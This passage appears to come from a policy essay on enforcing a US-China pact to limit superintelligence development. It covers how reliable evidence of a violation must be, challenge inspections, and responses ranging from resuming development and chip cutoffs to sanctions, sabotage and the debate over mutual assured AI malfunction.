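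Iklé's RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) sorted the possible consequences of a violation. World opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might respond politically. It could also take military measures, either to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement or to go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He also doubted that just restoring the situation would deter anyone, since a cheater would gain if it went undetected and break even if it was caught.

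In the first payoff table, complying is worth 3 and successful cheating is worth 4. If a violator that gets caught only has to stop, it returns to 3, so cheating is the better bet unless detection is certain. If a penalty lowers its score to 2.5, cheating is no better than complying once the chance of detection reaches two thirds. The one-third chance calculated earlier was enough only because getting caught set off a full race, which is worth 1. Iklé therefore wanted responses that left the violator worse off, and he warned that the injured side would have to accept higher defence spending and more military competition to carry them out.

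Unlike the weapons Iklé had in mind, AI may give the complying side a helpful deterrent: if both governments believe that a race could end in catastrophe, resuming it would itself punish the violator. But it would punish the complying side just as much, which makes the threat to resume harder to believe.

### How good does the evidence have to be?

Suppose analysts examine 1,000 suspicious buildings, 5% of which hold a banned data centre. Their test, perhaps a comparison of satellite images with electricity records, catches 90% of violations and flags 10% of innocent buildings.

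| | Real violations | Innocent sites | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspicious sites | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Sites the first test flags | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Sites a second, independent test also flags | About 41 | About 10 | 81% |

A government that treated every flagged site as a violation would be wrong about two times out of three, even though the test is 90% accurate. Innocent sites are so much more common than violations that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If only 1% of the suspicious sites were violations, just 8% of the flagged sites would be real violations.

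A second test helps a great deal, but the two tests together miss about ten of the 50 violations, compared with five for the first test alone. The tests' errors may also be related, because a factory that gives off as much heat as a data centre probably also uses as much electricity, so both tests could wrongly flag it.

How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If the probability of a violation is 32%, acting makes sense only if ignoring a real violation would do more than about twice as much harm as acting on a false alarm. Requesting a visit easily passes that test, but an airstrike on a hospital's computers would not.

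Leaders also have to convince the public and their allies. Iklé thought the evidence must strike the public as "authoritative and impartial", and the United States has sometimes failed to provide such evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It couldn't prove the charge, and many allies concluded that they couldn't rely on American evidence, according to Roberts. Governments may also dispute the evidence to avoid imposing sanctions.

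The best evidence may be too sensitive to publish. According to War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*, Washington couldn't release its evidence about Russia's banned missile without exposing how it got that evidence. A tip from an engineer inside a secret Chinese AI project would be even harder to share, because Beijing might need only a few details to identify the engineer.

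### Challenge inspections and a joint commission

A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspicious site at short notice, can turn secret intelligence into evidence that both sides have seen. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give the host country 24 hours to open the site. Until then, foreign officials could watch it and search anyone who left. The host would have time to delete files but not to remove 100,000 chips from a building.

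The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country. Visiting all 140 sites that the first test flagged would take seven years, and visiting the 50 or so that failed both tests would take two and a half. Inspectors would have to begin with the largest sites.

A more serious weakness is that Washington and Beijing would both have to approve each inspection, so the accused country could veto it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. A two-country pact could similarly let an inspection proceed unless both governments reject it.

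When evidence is too ambiguous to justify a search, officials from both sides would discuss it privately in a joint commission, as American and Soviet officials did in the Standing Consultative Commission from the 1970s. This would resolve many false alarms, for example when the accused country showed that an unexplained power line fed an aluminium smelter. MIRI's draft would give the accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain, compared with ten days to explain under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

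A commission can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can't make a determined violator stop. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. Soviet diplomats said for years that it was for tracking spacecraft. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989, after Washington refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. The United States could tolerate a six-year wait over one unfinished radar, but that would be too long to wait over a training run.

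Sometimes the evidence of a violation is plain and the other side still does not act. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, examines the Krasnoyarsk radar, violations by Iraq and North Korea, and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. In March 1936 German troops openly marched into the demilitarised Rhineland, and neither France nor Britain used force to remove them. Iklé expected such hesitation, because the injured side often values other policies more than responding to a violation. An American president who learned of a small AI violation while trying to renew the trade truce might prefer to say nothing.

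### The possible responses

| Response | Speed | Cost to the side using it | Does it restore the balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Days with a ready reserve, otherwise months | Its own share of the danger of a race | Often for the leader, less so for the follower |
| Cutting off chips | Days to order, a year or more to have much effect | Lost sales and retaliation | No, but it limits how fast the violator can grow |
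| Sanctions by a coalition | Months to years | Lost trade and favours to partners | No |
| Cyber sabotage | Hours, after long preparation | Reprisals, and the loss of a secret method | For as long as repairs take |
| Military attack | Hours to days | A risk of nuclear war | Partly, since copies of a model may survive |

### Resuming development

If one side breaks a limit, the other can stop complying with it. The law of treaties would normally permit this after a material breach. The response is quick and doesn't need anyone else's consent.

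In Gan's model, a threat to restart is believable if the complying side would gain more than it lost by restarting. In the main example, it would regain control over the future worth 1.2, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, and take on added costs and risks worth 0.8. With Gan's other figures unchanged, restarting is no longer worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe in an open race passes about 53%.

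Gan assumes that every finding of a violation is true. If governments resumed development on evidence as weak as the first test above, two out of three races would start by mistake. Gan also assumes that resuming gives each country half of the control over the future, which is optimistic for the country that is behind. If the United States cheated while already ahead, China could resume development and still be further behind than when the pact began.

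A complying side can restart quickly only if it has kept chips, engineers and up-to-date plans. Suppose a violator secretly runs 100,000 H100s for 58 days, as in the earlier example, and reaches 2 × 10^26 FLOP before the other side responds. The violator then continues at the same speed. The table shows how long the complying side would need to match the violator's total using its reserve of chips, and how long that reserve would take to reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP if its owner broke the pact instead.

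| Reserve, in H100s | Time to catch up with the violator | Time to reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Never, while the violator continues | 58 days |
| 200,000 | 58 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 15 days | 12 days |
| 1,000,000 | 6 days | 6 days |

A larger reserve gives better protection against a hidden cluster but also allows a faster breakout. If both countries keep 500,000 chips ready, either could do in 12 days what the hidden cluster did in 58. Even if the complying side matched the violator's FLOP, it would still lack what the violator's researchers had learned from two months of experiments.

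Delay also makes the reserve less effective. If the side with 500,000 chips needed 60 days to reassemble its team and prepare its software, it would catch up about 90 days after the alarm instead of 15.

The opposite policy is to keep no reserve. MIRI considers destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. It decides against this because people would lose the use of existing AI and it thinks inspectors can monitor the chips well enough. Another objection is that if every declared chip were destroyed, a government that had hidden 100,000 would have no competitor, and the complying side would have nothing to restart with.

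As a compromise, the reserve could stay in use for permitted work, with millions of chips running existing models for customers at declared sites. If slow connections divided those sites into small pods, engineers would have to rewire them before a large training run. Inspectors would see that work begin, which would give both sides warning of an open breakout. But the rewiring would also delay an honest country when it needed to restart, while a violator with a hidden cluster would already have its cables in place.

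MIRI also mentions chips that run only while several governments keep renewing their licences. If one country cheated, the others could let its licences lapse and its declared chips would stop, but a hidden cluster of older chips would keep working. Rival governments would also have to trust each other not to react to a false alarm by shutting down chips their economies depend on.

### Cutting off chips and trade

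The leader's other quick option is to stop selling chips to China. Washington could issue the order within days, but chips already in China would keep working, and a hidden cluster of 100,000 could finish its training run without new ones. The effect would grow over time. If American compute doubled every six months while China's stood still, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would quadruple in a year. The actual change would be smaller because China makes many of its own chips.

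Koopmanschap and Barten note that governments could, in the worst case, halt the production of new chips, because so few factories can make them. That would stop a violator from expanding its chip supply, but it would also stop everyone else.

A threat to cut off chips is strongest when China can buy them. The United States already restricts China's access, so it has less to take away unless an agreement first relaxes the controls. If it then restored them, American chipmakers would lose sales, and China could retaliate by withholding minerals.

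China has no equivalent power over American chips. Withholding minerals or closing its market to American companies would not stop a training run already under way in Texas. China would therefore have fewer good responses to the same violation than the United States would, and Chinese negotiators might ask for stricter inspections to make up for this.

### Sanctions by a coalition

Iklé thought economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and would probably fail without military measures behind them. North Korea's record supports both points. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with Pyongyang for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in bringing North Korea's leaders to a deal. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a nuclear bomb. The UN imposed sanctions,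 but North Korea kept building weapons.

Coalitions are also hard to hold together. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments in Iraq's, because they felt safe from a distant offender. Superintelligence would threaten every country, which might make a coalition easier to form. But most countries trade heavily with both the United States and China, and either power could veto UN sanctions.

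Sanctions wouldn't take away a model the violator had already trained, but they could add the penalty that Iklé wanted on top of a faster response.

### Sabotage and attack

MIRI's draft treaty is unusually explicit about the use of force. Any member with credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", such as hacking the project, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. These would be a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression.

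MIRI cites several precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. Iraq was bombed in 1998 after obstructing UN inspectors. None of these targets had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States both do. If foreign missiles hit its data centres, neither country is likely to accept that a treaty forbids it to respond.

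Hacking a data centre is less dangerous than bombing it, but the damage may be temporary. An operator can restore damaged software from a backup and continue from the last saved copy of the model. Missiles would destroy the chips, which might take many months to replace. But a violator that had already copied the model elsewhere could keep running it on a much smaller cluster.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

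Threats of sabotage might hold back a race to superintelligence even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued this in 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, and they called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They reasoned that a country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would rather disable its project than wait for it to succeed, and that no country would try to build superintelligence alone if it knew this.

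The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM works by preventing a project from finishing, not by retaliating for an attack. They think AI projects are easy to disrupt because frontier data centres are too big and hot to bury, most companies have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They recommend that governments discuss which projects they find intolerable, agree on a ladder of responses that begins with milder interference, and avoid protecting their own AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as an escalation.

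*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that such a standoff could be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Both conditions are in doubt.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that countries may struggle to tell how far a rival's AI has advanced. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better training method may matter more. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials despite years of close attention to Chinese AI. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, many of them at several sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than analysts could recognise it. The spying needed to watch a rival would also help a country steal the rival's methods. The rival might also spread false information to appear further behind than it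 was.

False alarms and missed violations would both be dangerous. China might buy large numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud service, and Washington might attack because it mistook this for a rush to build superintelligence. Or American agencies might miss a real project. Arnold fears that each government would consider striking first because it expected the other to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that two countries building superintelligence in secret would already be tempted to attack on poor information, and that talks about which projects are acceptable would make such an attack less likely. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a race without MAIM would be calm. But each government would still lack reliable information about the other's projects, and one that had announced it would sabotage certain projects might feel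 more pressure to act on a doubtful report.

Critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear line for when to respond. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI development is gradual. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a very large number of AI systems design their successors without human help. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. Washington has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, they note, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a grid shutdown, whereas a laboratory could begin fully autonomous research without any visible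 change outside the building.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise the objection closest to Iklé's. They argue that a country loses its project whether it stops or is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it almost no reason to stop, and trying at least offers a chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They argue that it would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions in time for others to consider harsher steps.

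Those harsher steps carry the greatest risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to contrast this with the Cold War. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of the attempt. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

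[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 10, the prize must exceed 12 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, and 100 to justify one with a 10% chance. An arsenal that can survive a first strike therefore makes waiting safe. The paper argues that a country that loses the race to AGI would have no such arsenal, so waiting would be dangerous. This assumes that the winner could neutralise the loser's nuclear weapons, which is uncertain. While a country's nuclear weapons remain usable, they protect it if it waits, but they also make bombing its data centres extremely risky.

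A pact with inspections would partly solve the problem of observing the other side's projects, and would give each side an accurate list of targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to such a pact, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to show that its project is harmless.

Two other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience and draws on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A country that could withstand an AI-driven attack would have less to fear from a rival's temporary lead, and more time to check its evidence before responding. Protecting power grids and hospitals would threaten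 nobody, but protecting the AI projects themselves would conflict with MAIM, which works only while each side can disable the other's projects.
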